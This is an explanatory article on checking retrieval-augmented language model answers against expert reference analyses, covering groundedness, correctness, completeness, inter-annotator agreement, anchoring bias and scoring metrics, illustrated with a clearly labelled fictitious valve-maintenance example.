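# Checking retrieval-augmented language model answers against expert analyses of technical documents

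## What is being checked when an answer is compared with an expert's analysis?

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) lets a language model answer questions about documents that were not in its training data. The system searches a document collection for passages relevant to the question, and the model then writes an answer from the results. In *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2026) trace the term to a 2020 paper by Patrick Lewis and colleagues, and call RAG the default way to adapt a model to knowledge it lacks, such as a client's files or yesterday's news.

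Maintenance manuals, permits and regulations suit the method well because they run to hundreds of pages, they change, and the people who need them are often short of time. Ha, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Technician Search Burden*, built a RAG system for the 961-page maintenance manual of the Cessna 172, a common light aircraft. They cite earlier research estimating that aircraft technicians spend 20 to 40 percent of their time searching the manual.

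A wrong answer about a technical document can lead to an injury, a broken rule or a voided approval. Testers therefore ask the system questions that an expert has already answered from the same documents, and compare its answers with the expert's, called the reference analysis.

### From a manual to an answer

Take an invented case. A technician at a processing plant asks a RAG system how to replace the seal on a valve. (The plant, the valve and the manual are all fictitious.)

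Before anyone asks a question, the software splits the manual into passages, which practitioners call chunks. Huwiler, Stockinger and Fürst (2025), in *VersionRAG*, split their documents every 512 tokens, where a token is a word or part of a word. Ha and colleagues instead store each page as an image to preserve diagrams and tables.

To build the index, an embedding model turns each chunk into a long list of numbers, so that passages on similar subjects get similar lists. When the technician types the question, the system converts it into the same kind of list and retrieves the chunks whose lists are closest, usually measured by the cosine of the angle between the two lists treated as vectors. Both of those systems retrieve five chunks, while the medical system that Kim, Sohn and colleagues (2025) tested in *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* retrieves sixteen. Many systems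 add a reranking step, in which another model reorders the retrieved chunks and drops the weaker ones.

The surviving chunks go into the prompt with the question, and the language model generates an answer, usually with citations. A citation shows the reader where to check, but it proves little by itself. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024) describes a request to Lexis+ AI, a commercial legal research tool, for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional. The tool returned a real case with an opinion written by someone else.

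In newer "agentic" systems, the language model controls whether to search, what to search for and when to stop. Tang and colleagues point out that the stages stay the same and only control over them moves from the designer to the model. The technician still gets an answer built from whatever the search retrieved.

### What the expert supplies

An expert on the fictitious valve reads the current manual, revision 5, and writes down what a proper answer must contain:

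1. Isolate the supply line and lock it out.
2. Vent the trapped pressure through the drain port.
3. Remove the bonnet bolts in a crosswise order.
4. Lift the stem straight out.
5. Pick out the old seal with a plastic tool.
6. Clean the groove with a lint-free cloth.
7. Fit a new seal of fluorocarbon rubber.
8. Refit the bonnet with its arrow pointing downstream.
9. Tighten the bonnet bolts to 85 N·m.
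10. Test for leaks at working pressure before returning the valve to service.

Each line is a claim, meaning one statement that can be true or false by itself. Real references look similar, but they differ in how much of the work the expert did. The 200 medical questions that Kim and colleagues used came with expert answers. For 100 of them, the original dataset already divided each answer into "must-have" and "nice-to-have" statements. For the other 100, the researchers had the language model GPT-4o extract the statements and sort them the same way. The 200 answers yielded 1,925 must-have statements. For the Cessna manual, a language model drafted 400 questions with answers, and two researchers in aircraft maintenance and two certified technicians then reviewed them. Reviewing a draft takes less work than writing an analysis from scratch, but it can lead the reviewer to accept what is already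 on the page.

Wherever the reference comes from, it limits what a test can find. Tang and colleagues make this point about evaluation data in general. A tester who has only the correct answer can judge correctness, but needs notes on the evidence behind it to check whether the documents support the answer.

### Grounded, correct and complete

Suppose the system, on three different days, gives the technician three different answers.

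Answer A contains claims 2 to 10, all true, but leaves out claim 1, the instruction to isolate and lock out the supply. That instruction is in the manual's general safety chapter, far from the page on seals, and the search did not return it. A technician who follows answer A would open the drain port on a live line.

Answer B has all ten steps, but gives the bolt torque as 58 N·m. The retrieved page has 85. The model swapped the digits.

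Answer C also has ten steps, and each matches the passage it cites. The passages come from revision 4, which specified a nitrile rubber seal. Revision 5 replaced nitrile with fluorocarbon, and the collection still holds both revisions.

All three answers are faulty, but in different ways. An answer is grounded if the retrieved passages support it, even if those passages are wrong or outdated. It is correct if it is true according to the reference or the governing document. It is complete if it contains everything the reference requires. Answer A is grounded and correct but incomplete. Answer B is wrong and, on the torque, also ungrounded. Answer C is grounded but wrong.

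People often confuse these properties, partly because the terminology is inconsistent. *RAGChecker* (Ru, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) defines *faithfulness* as the share of an answer's claims that the retrieved chunks support. The grading instructions in *RAG-TESTER* (2026) use the same word for whether the answer is "grounded compared to the correct answer", which is closer to correctness. A faithfulness score of 0.9 therefore means little unless the reader knows which text the grader compared the answer with.

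The term *grounded* has a similar problem. Magesh and colleagues note that in computer science it refers to adherence to the documents supplied, regardless of their relevance or accuracy. They use it in a legal sense, for answers that rest on the law in force. Answer C is grounded in the first sense and, in their term, "misgrounded" in the second. The computer-science sense is narrower and more convenient for testing, because it separates whether the model stuck to its passages from whether those were the right passages. *CanLegalRAGBench* (2026), a test set on Canadian case law, explicitly adopts this sense and defines groundedness as support by the evidence provided "rather than independent legal correctness".

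A correct answer can also lack grounding. If the model produced 85 N·m from its training data while the retrieved pages gave no torque value, the number would be right, but nobody could trace it to a source. The model's answer would also stay at 85 N·m after the manufacturer changed the specification.

Completeness gets the least attention of the three. Magesh and colleagues code a response as correct if what it says is accurate, even if it does not fully address the question. This is defensible in legal research, where the lawyer will read further, but the same rule would pass answer A about the valve. Kim and colleagues avoid this problem by having medical experts score both whether each statement in the answer is true and whether the answer contains each must-have statement.

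### How an old revision gets into an answer

Answer C is realistic even for a careful plant, which might not delete revision 4. Collections often keep old versions on purpose, because older equipment may still need them, and similarity search is poor at telling versions apart. *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) gives the example of a policy amended from "30 days" to "60 days". The two texts differ by one number, so they get almost the same similarity score for any question about the time limit.

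Huwiler and colleagues measured the effect on 34 software documents that exist in several versions. With the best of the three language models they tried, an ordinary RAG system answered 58 of 100 questions correctly. On the 20 questions that asked for content from a particular version, it got 11 right, while a system built to track versions got all 20. The sample is small and the models are no longer new, but the mix-up starts in the search, before the language model receives any text, and a better model can correct it only if the chunk shows which revision it came from.

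Outside software, the law can determine which version of a document applies. In US aviation, *§ 43.13 Performance rules (general)* in the eCFR, the online code of federal regulations, requires people who maintain aircraft to use the methods in the "current" manufacturer's manual or airworthiness instructions, or other methods acceptable to the regulator. Quoting last year's manual accurately is therefore not enough to show that a method meets this requirement.

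### Counting claims

With both texts split into claims, two fractions describe most of the comparison. Ru and colleagues define them this way:

- Claim precision = correct claims in the answer ÷ all claims in the answer.
- Claim recall = reference claims that the answer contains ÷ all claims in the reference.

Precision falls when the answer states something wrong (an error of commission), and recall falls when it leaves out something required (an error of omission). Groundedness, like precision, is the fraction of the answer's claims that are supported, but the claims are checked against the retrieved passages instead of the reference.

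| Answer | Grounded claims | Claim precision | Claim recall | Fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9/9 | 9/9 | 9/10 | No lockout |
| B | 9/10 | 9/10 | 9/10 | 58 N·m instead of 85 |
| C | 10/10 | 9/10 | 9/10 | Seal material from revision 4 |

Answer A lowers only recall. Answers B and C lower both precision and recall, because a wrong torque is a false claim and also replaces the true one. *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026) similarly keeps omission and incorrectness as separate codes and applies both when an answer is both incomplete and incorrect.

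Ru and colleagues define precision so that a claim counts as correct only if the reference supports it, which means a true and useful step that the expert left out would lower the score. *RAG-TESTER* instead tells its grader to reward an answer that is more complete than the reference. For a safety document, it is sensible to check unmatched claims against the manual.

Many papers combine the two fractions into their harmonic mean, F1, which is 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall). Answer A gets 0.95, and B and C get 0.90. A scores highest even though following it would lead a technician to open a live line. This happens because F1 gives every claim equal weight, although the lockout matters more than the lint-free cloth.

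That is why tests of safety-related systems count critical errors separately. A critical error is a wrong or missing claim that could by itself lead to serious harm or to an invalid decision. The definition has to exist before the test. The missing lockout would qualify under almost any wording, but whether a torque a third too low or an outdated seal qualifies depends on what the pipe carries, and a team that has already seen the scores will be tempted to decide it in the system's favour. (Some schemes grade severity in several steps instead of two.)

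Omissions deserve particular suspicion because nothing in the answer shows that something is missing. In *Analyzing Quality-Latency-Resource Trade-offs in a Technical Documentation RAG Assistant Using LoRA Adaptation* (2026), 24 of 100 sampled failing answers from a technical-documentation assistant were incomplete. *A Retrieval-Augmented Language Assistant for Unmanned Aircraft Safety Assessment and Regulatory Compliance* (2026) reports that when the search was weak, or the relevant text was spread across several chunks, answers about drone rules stayed plausible but tended to lose conditions, exceptions and thresholds, which is also how Answer A went wrong.

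### Why the retrieved passages are not enough

Software can check every answer against the retrieved passages without using an expert's time, which is expensive. This check would catch answer B, whose torque contradicts the retrieved page, but it would pass A and C.

*Automated Call for Action* (Jurkevicius and Hsu, 2026) describes a system that reads incident notices from two neighbouring coke plants in the Netherlands, retrieves permit conditions and drafts reports for environmental inspectors. The two plants have different conditions, written in very similar language. Across four search methods tested on the same 74 incidents, the automated faithfulness score varied only from 0.79 to 0.83, but the share of reports that cited the other plant's conditions ranged from zero to 58.1 percent. The method that made this mistake most often had a faithfulness score of 0.82, slightly above the 0.81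 of a method that made it half as often. The reports were faithful to the conditions the search returned, even when those conditions were for the wrong plant.

The researchers could count that error only because they had labelled every permit condition by plant and checked the labels by hand. They add that the count of zero shows that their filter worked as intended, not that the system picked the right conditions for the incident.

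Specific checks like theirs could arguably make a full reference unnecessary. *AuditKIT* (2026), a software toolkit for evaluating language models, notes that in regulated settings such as banking, a grounded answer can rest on a "stale, unauthorized, or misattributed source". It offers one such check, which determines without a language model whether each document was current on the date of the decision. Applied to the valve manual, this check would stop answer C without an expert reading the answer.

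Answer A is harder to fault because its passages are current, its claims are true and its citations support them. *AuditKIT* has a test for missing evidence, but it requires someone who knows the subject to list the passages that suffice for each question. Comparing the answer with its retrieved passages cannot help either, because the page on isolating the supply was not retrieved. A checker can detect this omission only if someone who knows valves has written down claim 1 beforehand.

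## How is an expert reference made, and how far can it be trusted?

The valve reference contains the lockout because the expert who wrote it looked in the general safety chapter. If the expert had stopped at the page on seals, as the search did, answer A would have matched the reference perfectly. Mistakes in a reference carry over into the scores, so it is worth preparing the reference carefully before the system answers anything.

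### Writing the reference

The team first lists the documents with their revision numbers and decides which revision governs on the date of the test. For the valve, that is revision 5.

Someone then writes the question, which should specify everything the answer depends on. For example, "How do I replace the seal?" has no single right answer if the plant owns two models of the valve, so the question should name the model. Otherwise, the expert will assume one model, the system may assume the other, and the grader will count the difference as an error.

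Two experts each use the governing documents to answer the question, without seeing each other's work or any model's. Suppose the first expert writes the ten claims given earlier, and the second writes nine, leaving out the lint-free cloth and naming a wooden pick instead of a plastic tool.

A third person, the adjudicator, settles these differences by checking the manual and notes the page that decides each one. The fictitious manual recommends a lint-free cloth but does not require it, so claim 6 stays in as optional and the other nine are required. The manual forbids only metal tools, so the adjudicator records the wooden pick as an acceptable alternative, since a grader could otherwise mark a correct answer wrong.

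The team should keep both original answers afterwards. They show how far two competent people differed, and nobody can reconstruct them later.

### Agreement and chance

Suppose the two experts also sort the same 100 candidate claims, taken from the whole set of questions, into required and optional:

| | Second expert: required | Second expert: optional |
|---|---|---|
| First expert: required | 85 | 5 |
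| First expert: optional | 5 | 5 |

They agree on 90 claims, which sounds good. But each of them calls 90 percent of the claims required, and two people who handed out labels at random at that rate would still agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82 percent. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement) = (0.90 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82) = 0.44

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. If both experts had split the claims evenly between the two labels, the same 90 agreements would have given a kappa of 0.80.

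Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement, and is 0.45 here. It also works with more than two raters, with missing ratings, and with scales where a disagreement between 1 and 5 is worse than one between 4 and 5.

The low figure reflects a real problem in the table. Of the 15 claims that at least one expert called optional, the experts agreed on only five. Any score that counts only required claims will depend on which expert decided what was required.

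When one label is very rare, both coefficients are hard to interpret without the whole table of the experts' labels. In *Beyond Majority Vote*, Cecil and Freedman (2026) had pairs of medical experts check the same passages of chatbot answers for factual errors. The pairs agreed on 92 of 114 passages, or 81 percent, yet alpha was 0.05. In 90 of those 92 cases both experts saw an error, so there were almost no error-free passages to show whether they could tell the difference. The 95% confidence interval for alpha (a range computed so that it contains the true value in 95 percent of repeated tests) ran from −0.12 to 0.27.

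Low agreement also limits what a system's score can mean. The second expert's labels score 90 percent against the first's, so a system that scores 90 percent is as close to the first expert as a colleague is. A system that scores 92 percent may be better, or may just happen to match more of the first expert's habits.

A careful system could still score above 90. *Same Output, Different Gold* (Kulshreshtha, Dalmia and Mukherji, 2026) points out that one inconsistent annotator can lower agreement without limiting what such a system achieves. The annotators in that study marked personal information in text. The paper reports no chance-corrected coefficient, because annotators who choose freely where to mark have no fixed number of chances to agree.

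The same difficulty arises when two experts write claims from scratch. The F1 between their lists is a workable substitute, but it depends on the matching rule. For the valve, F1 is 0.84 if the wooden pick counts as a mismatch and 0.95 if it counts as a match.

### AIReg-Bench: experts judging compliance

In *AIReg-Bench*, Marino, Hunter and colleagues (2026) built a reference for judging whether an AI system's technical documentation shows that the system complies with a given article of the EU's AI Act, which can't be settled by looking up a value. Real documentation is rarely public, and paying experts to write it would cost too much, so they had a language model, GPT-4.1 mini, write it in three steps. It first described fictional systems for eight uses that the Act treats as high-risk, such as credit scoring and emergency dispatch. For each system and article, it then drew up a "compliance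 profile" setting out whether and how the system should breach the article. Finally, it wrote the documentation to fit the profile, with instructions to show any breach without announcing it.

The result was 120 excerpts on five articles, which cover risk management, data, record keeping, human oversight, and accuracy and security. The researchers steered a third of the excerpts towards compliance and the rest towards breaches. The answer key came from six legal experts, not from the planted breaches. The experts were a mix of law students, law graduates and qualified lawyers, and all listed regulation among their specialisms.

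Three of the six experts scored each excerpt's probability of compliance from 1 (very low) to 5 (very high) and wrote a short justification. The instructions barred them from using language models and suggested 20 minutes per excerpt, at which pace the 360 scores would take about 120 hours. The experts also rated how believable each excerpt was as real documentation, and the median rating was 4 out of 5.

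Alpha for the compliance scores was 0.651, which Marino and colleagues call moderate and too low for strong conclusions. Two of the six experts accounted for much of the disagreement, one leaning low by 0.92 points and the other high by 0.60. Excluding them would have raised alpha to 0.786, but the researchers kept them to avoid choosing experts after seeing the results.

The reference score was the median of the three experts' scores. A median is stable and easy to compute, but it can hide an important disagreement. One excerpt about credit scoring got scores of 1, 5 and 5, so its median is 5. The expert who gave it a 1, meaning a very low probability of compliance, had no effect on the reference. In a safety test, a split like that should go to an adjudicator.

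Ten models then scored the same excerpts with the text of the article in view. Gemini 2.5 Pro came closest to the experts, with a weighted kappa of 0.863 (a version of kappa that penalises disagreements by the square of their distance). It gave exactly the median score on 60 percent of excerpts and was more than one point away on only 7 of the 120. o3-mini was the furthest from the experts, with a kappa of 0.624. It scored 54.2 percent of excerpts higher than they did and only 1.7 percent lower. Scoring too high is the more worrying error in a compliance check, because it means passing systems the experts doubted. GPT-4o's kappa fell from 0.775 to 0.654 when it had only the number of the article and not the text.

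The model's 0.863 against the experts' 0.651 does not show that the model did better, because the two coefficients are different and the median of three experts is a steadier target than any one of them. A fairer comparison is to set one expert aside and check whether the model or that expert is closer to the other two. On 60 excerpts, Gemini 2.5 Pro passed this test against all three experts, GPT-5 and Grok 4 passed against two, and the other seven models passed against none.

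All ten models are now at least a year old. The task was also easier than a RAG system's in one respect, because each model received the relevant article and a single excerpt, and did not have to search for documents or avoid outdated revisions.

### How far the reference moves the score

Kulshreshtha and colleagues measured how a score changes when only the reference changes. Their benchmark held 24,939 prompts in six languages. Two annotators had marked the personal information in nearly every prompt, the benchmark's pipeline had combined their work into the official reference, and an expert reviewer had marked a sample from scratch. On 2,628 prompts that had all of these versions, the researchers scored each annotator's work as if it were a system's output, first against the official reference and then against the reviewer's.

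Between the two references, the first annotator's F1 fell from 91.62 to 86.67 and the second's from 88.79 to 86.79. The first annotator's lead of almost three points disappeared, although neither annotator's work had changed. In Hindi, the first annotator went from 4.0 points ahead to 1.3 behind. The 1.3-point deficit could be due to chance, but the 5.3-point swing is too large for that.

The cause was a default missing from every published description of the benchmark. Where the annotators disagreed and nobody adjudicated, the pipeline kept the first annotator's version in 98.7 percent of cases, so the official reference was partly a copy of one of the outputs being tested. Both outputs came from people, so the size of the effect on a model's score is unknown. But a RAG system would have the same advantage if its own drafts had been used to make the reference.

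Cecil and Freedman found a much larger swing. Their material was chatbot answers to questions about cystic fibrosis and children's infectious diseases, divided into short sections. First-pass annotators, who included medical professionals, students in medical training and AI researchers, marked the sections that contained factual errors. GPT-5 did the same as an LLM judge, meaning a language model that grades another model's answer. The researchers sent 834 sections, nearly all of them disputed, to medical experts and separately to fact-checkers who looked for published evidence. They then scored GPT-5's original verdicts against three versions of the reference:

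| Reference | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only sections on which all first-pass annotators agreed | 2% | 83% | 4 |
| The same, plus medical experts' rulings | 90% | 71% | 80 |
| The same, plus fact-checkers' rulings | 90% | 80% | 85 |

The annotators unanimously agreed on an error in only six sections, so nearly everything GPT-5 flagged looked like a false alarm. The adjudicators decided that most of those flags were right. An individual first-pass annotator had caught only about a fifth of the errors identified by the adjudicators' rulings.

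The scores of 80 and 85 somewhat overstate GPT-5's performance. The adjudicators saw sections selected partly on the basis of its flags, and they read its comments before giving a final verdict. When the researchers ran GPT-5 again without adjudicating the new flags, both precision and recall dropped, though recall stayed far above a single annotator's.

Adjudication of this kind also misses mistakes that all the experts make, because it only settles disagreements. In the valve case, if both experts forget the lockout, they won't disagree about it, so the adjudicator won't review it.

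### Wrong answers in published keys

Published benchmarks get far more scrutiny than a plant's private test set, but their answer keys still contain errors. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, looked for these errors in seven benchmarks using the answers of 114 models. Item response theory comes from educational testing and estimates how the chance of a right answer rises with the test-taker's ability. Land and Bikel searched for items on which stronger models were more likely to contradict the key.

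Of the 200 most suspicious items, 95 percent of those with a clear answer had a wrong key. GPT-5.4 judged the keys by combining the verdicts of several strong models, so this result partly relies on models to confirm other models' judgments. In one item, the answer that the key marked as better claimed that women in Japan are expected to take the lead in business meetings.

Some of these errors came from mechanical labelling rules, and others from older datasets that the benchmark's makers copied without checking. A company that builds its reference from old training material runs the same risk. Other items had no single defensible answer, a problem that a list of acceptable alternatives is meant to prevent.

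A cruder version of the method works less well. Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, flagged cybersecurity questions on which most models disagreed with the answer key. An automated checker with access to search examined 998 of them, confirmed that the key was wrong for 238 and dismissed 653 as false alarms, so 23.8 percent of the flags it examined were right. This is not the benchmarks' error rate, because the researchers selected these questions for being disputed.

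For a small test set, this method is best used to flag reference answers for rechecking. If several good models agree with each other and contradict the reference, an expert should consult the manual again. The method cannot catch mistakes that the models share with the reference.

### Should experts see the model's answer first?

A language model drafted the reference answers for the Cessna manual, and people then reviewed them. The usual objection to this shortcut is anchoring, people's tendency to stay close to the first answer they see.

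Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, tested how a model's suggestions affect the reference labels people produce. Crowdworkers sorted 200 quotations from community conversations by theme, with five workers per quotation. The same GPT-4 labels had an F1 of 0.47 against labels from workers who had no help and 0.79 against labels from workers who had seen GPT-4's suggestions. Workers took 54 seconds per quotation without suggestions and between 66 and 79 seconds with them, though they may have spent part of the extra time answering a question about how helpful the suggestions were.

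Those were crowdworkers on a subjective task, and Schroeder and colleagues say specialists might resist better. Evidence from medicine suggests they do, but not by enough. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues studied radiologists who rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, the 27 radiologists saw 50 mammograms, 12 of them with a wrong suggestion. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3 percent correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5 percent when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7 and 19.8 percent. Part of the gap may exist because right suggestions helped, and the wrong ones were deliberate, but such a large drop among experienced specialists is hard to dismiss.

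Even experts trained in AI can be misled by its errors. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* summarises a randomised trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. Those whose ChatGPT advice contained planted errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning than those who got error-free advice.

Siddique (2026), in *The Competence Shadow*, offers a mathematical model of the effect in safety engineering. An engineer who starts from an AI's list of hazards tends to think in the list's categories, spends most of the time checking what is already there, and doubts any finding the list lacks. Managers who see how fast the draft appeared may also cut the schedule. Suppose the engineer alone would find 85 percent of the hazards and the AI finds 65 percent. The share they find together is then

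0.65 + 0.35 × 0.85 × *f*

where *f* is the fraction of the engineer's normal ability that survives these four effects. Siddique multiplies factors of 0.8, 0.3, 0.7 and 0.6 to get an *f* of about 0.10, and the total comes to 68 percent, well below what the engineer would have found alone.

Those factors are assumptions. Siddique calls them illustrative and says that no measurements from safety engineering support them. The conclusion depends heavily on them. With *f* at 1, the total would be 95 percent. Reviewing the AI's list beats working alone if *f* exceeds about 0.67, but nobody knows whether it does for real engineers.

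The experiments do not settle this, because they mainly show people accepting suggestions, including wrong ones, whereas Siddique's model concerns hazards that the draft leaves out, as answer A leaves out the lockout. The data support well the claim that experts drift towards a wrong suggestion. It is plausible that a draft also makes engineers overlook what is missing from it, but for now this rests on theory.

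### The case for letting the model in

The opposing case starts from the fact that experts miss things too. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) argues that a hazard gets through only if the human and the AI both miss it. If a person finds 80 percent of hazards and an AI finds 70 percent, the two together miss 0.2 × 0.3 = 6 percent, provided their misses are unrelated. If the AI misses everything the person misses, the pair still misses 20 percent. Both can easily overlook a lockout in a distant chapter, for example. The paper adds that the gain depends on people acting on the AI's findings, and that complacency can keep them from doing so.

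There is some direct evidence that a model can find errors that experts missed. Cecil and Freedman ran GPT-5 over part of MedExpert, a dataset in which experts had marked errors in chatbots' medical answers. Medical adjudicators examined sections where GPT-5 flagged an error and the experts had marked none, and agreed with GPT-5 on 78 percent of them. Some of those errors were trivial or outside MedExpert's scope, but one concerned how much bleeding is normal after amniocentesis, a procedure that takes fluid from around a fetus.

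A checklist may give some of the same benefit without anchoring the expert on a particular answer. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors*, Martin-Boyle and colleagues watched ten scientists judge a system's answers about papers the scientists had written. The scientists readily noticed wrong and incomplete answers, and a written list of error types appeared to help them find subtle fabrications and citation errors they had missed. An expert writing a reference could use a similar list, with "isolation and lockout" near the top.

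Much of the dispute goes away if the expert writes first and sees the model's output afterwards. *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a study of how people and models label speakers' attributes in text, used this order to avoid anchoring, and the model still found several examples the annotators had missed. In Siddique's model, working in this order identifies 90 percent of hazards, compared with 85 percent for the engineer alone, though this result again depends on assumed factors.

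This method takes more work than correcting a draft. It also needs a precaution, because additions suggested by the system under test would bias the reference towards that system. For the valve, the team could show the experts answers from a different model, accept a new claim only if someone finds it in revision 5, and score the system against the reference both before and after the additions.

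## How is an answer scored against the reference?

The valve reference has nine required claims and an optional one about the lint-free cloth. A scoring method has to measure how much of the reference an answer contains and how much of the answer is wrong. Some methods count shared words and others check claims one at a time, and the two approaches can rank the same two answers in opposite orders.

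### Counting shared words

The oldest automatic scores compare wording. BLEU, developed for machine translation, measures how many of the answer's sequences of one to four words also occur in the reference, and lowers the score of answers shorter than the reference. ROUGE, developed for summarization, originally measured how much of the reference's wording appears in the answer. A common version, ROUGE-L, finds the longest series of words that both texts contain in the same order, with gaps allowed. It divides the length of that series by the length of each text and combines the two fractions into an F1 score.

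The reference's torque step, "Tighten the bonnet bolts to 85 N·m", has seven words, counting N·m as one. Answer B gives 58 instead of 85 but matches the other six words, so it scores 0.86. "Set bonnet bolt torque at 85 N·m" is correct but shares only three words with the reference, so it scores 0.43.

The wrong digit barely lowers the ROUGE-L score of a whole answer. The ten claims total 79 words. If answer B copies every word correctly except the torque value, its ROUGE-L is 78/79, or 0.99. Answer A, which omits the eight words about the lockout, scores 0.95.

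### Comparing embeddings

BERTScore tries to get around differences in wording. It gives every word an embedding that depends on the sentence around it, finds the most similar word in the other text, and averages these best matches:

BERTScore recall = sum of each reference word's best similarity to a word in the answer ÷ number of reference words

Precision is calculated the same way, but starting from the answer's words. Some versions give rare words more weight. "Screws" now gets credit for matching "bolts", but 58 also gets credit for matching 85, because both are numbers that appear in the same kinds of sentence. If their similarity were 0.8 and the other six words matched perfectly, the wrong torque step would score 0.97. Averaged over all 79 words, the score would be 0.997.

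Real scores are much like this invented one. *FinNuE* (2025), a set of financial sentences for testing such metrics, gives an example in which two sentences whose figures differ by 0.44 percentage points get a BERTScore of 0.9639. Two whose figures differ by 36 points get 0.9764, so the larger error gets the higher score.

Embedding a whole passage at once doesn't help check numbers. *Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (2025) tested 13 embedding models on finding the text with the right number, and their average accuracy was 0.54, where guessing would give 0.50. With four-digit integers they did no better than guessing. The paper attributes this to training that rewards models for capturing what a sentence or paragraph is about, which seldom depends on an exact figure. Most of the models in *Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways* (2026) organised numbers more by how they look than by their size,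 so 901 could be closer to 101 than 99 is.

A dropped or added "not" is just as hard to detect with embedding similarity. In *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026), changing "may be available" to "may very well be available" in a long sentence about grant funding gives a similarity of 0.96. Negating one of the sentences gives 0.98. In a maintenance manual, the number or the "not" is often the most important part of the sentence. Embeddings can still help a grader find which reference claim an answer corresponds to, but the grader needs another method to decide whether the two agree.

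### Entailment, and the problem of true additions

Textual entailment is a more useful test, in which a model estimates whether one text implies another, contradicts it or does neither. "Tighten to 85 N·m" contradicts "tighten to 58 N·m", so a good entailment model should flag answer B.

The order of the texts determines which errors the model can find. If the reference comes first, the model checks whether each statement in the answer follows from it, which finds errors of commission. Answer A would pass despite omitting the lockout, because everything in it follows from the reference. To find the omission, the tester has to reverse the order and check whether each reference claim follows from the answer.

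Putting the reference first also creates false alarms, because a true statement that the expert didn't write down does not follow from the reference. Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, measured how often this happens. Three small open models answered 300 general-knowledge questions, and a human annotator marked which of the 900 answers contained a factual error. A second annotator independently marked 300 of them, and the two agreed with a kappa of 0.81. The researchers then labelled the same answers automatically. For the 300 answers from Llama-3-8B, of which 134 contained an error, the results were:

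| Method | Kappa with the human | Correct answers flagged (of 166) | Wrong answers missed (of 134) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | 0.35 | 25 | 68 |
| BERTScore | 0.32 | 50 | 51 |
| Entailment by the reference | 0.05 | 155 | 1 |
| GPT-5.4, asked about support in the reference | 0.31 | 110 | 1 |
| GPT-5.4, asked about factual correctness | 0.78 | 20 | 13 |

ROUGE-L and BERTScore did this badly even though the researchers had tuned the cut-offs on human labels. The entailment model flagged nearly every correct answer, because the references were short and most answers included information that the references lacked.

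The last two rows show GPT-5.4 judging the same answers under two sets of instructions. The second set told it not to treat a statement as false merely because the reference lacked it. The clarification made much less difference for Claude Opus 4.7, whose kappa rose only from 0.71 to 0.76. Strong models evidently interpret the same vague instruction differently, so a report that names the judge but doesn't give its instructions omits important information.

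Valjakka and colleagues limit their conclusion to short-answer questions where factual correctness is the aim, but a RAG tester may want to find unsupported additions. A ten-claim reference also covers more than a one-line answer, so a true statement is less likely to be missing from it. Even so, it makes sense to give the grader three labels: the statement matches the reference, contradicts it, or does not appear in it. Statements with the third label are the ones to check against the manual.

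### Matching claims

Those labels work only if the grader applies them to one claim at a time, since a whole answer can match the reference in nine places and contradict it in a tenth. Claim matching therefore splits both texts first, usually with a language model, and then compares the claims. Let *m* be the number of matched claims, *w* the answer's claims that are wrong or unmatched, and *o* the reference claims that the answer omits. The F1 from earlier can then be written as:

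F1 = 2*m* ÷ (2*m* + *w* + *o*)

Answers A and B both have nine matches, but A scores 18/19 and B scores 18/20. The scores differ only because B's wrong torque counts in both *w* and *o*, while A's missing lockout counts only in *o*.

The ranking of the answers also depends on how the reference is split into claims. Claim 1 says to isolate the supply line and lock it out, and another grader could reasonably count that as two claims. Answer A would then omit two of eleven claims and fall to 0.90, while answer B would rise to 20/22, or 0.91, though neither answer has changed. A team should therefore fix the list of reference claims before the test instead of letting a model split the reference again on every run.

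### Vital and optional nuggets

A fixed list of this kind has been standard for over twenty years at the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a yearly series of shared tests organised by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Its assessors call the items nuggets. A nugget is a fact specific enough for an assessor to decide whether an answer contains it. Pradeep, Campos and colleagues (2025), in *The Great Nugget Recall*, describe how the 2024 RAG track used the method. An assessor reads the relevant documents, lists up to 20 nuggets for a question, and marks each as "vital" if a good answer must contain it or "okay" if it is merely worth having. The assessor then reads each system's answer and labels every nugget as supported, partially supported or not supported by it. The main score counts only vital nuggets and gives no credit for partial support:

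Strict vital score = vital nuggets the answer fully supports ÷ all vital nuggets

The valve reference has nine vital nuggets. Answer A contains eight of them, so it scores 8/9, or 0.89. A grader might call answer B's torque step partially supported because it says to tighten the bolts, but the strict rule gives no credit for partial support, so B also scores 0.89. Answer C, which names the old seal material, scores 0.89 too. An answer that left out only the lint-free cloth would score 1, because the cloth is not a vital nugget.

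The strict vital score is fairer than F1 in this example because it no longer gives the answer without the lockout the higher score. But it still gives the lockout and the direction of the bonnet's arrow equal weight, and distinguishing their importance requires a separate measure of severity. It also doesn't penalise false additions, so an answer with all nine vital claims and an invented instruction to soak the new seal in solvent would get full marks. Pradeep and colleagues stress that their scores measure only recall.

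TREC therefore checks citations separately. An assessor or a model compares each sentence with the first passage it cites and scores it 1 for full support, 0.5 for partial support and 0 for none. Weighted precision is the total score divided by the number of citations checked, and weighted recall is the total score divided by the number of sentences. If an answer has one fully supported sentence, one partially supported sentence and one with no citation, its precision is 1.5/2, or 0.75, and its recall is 1.5/3, or 0.50. This check measures groundedness, so answer C would pass.

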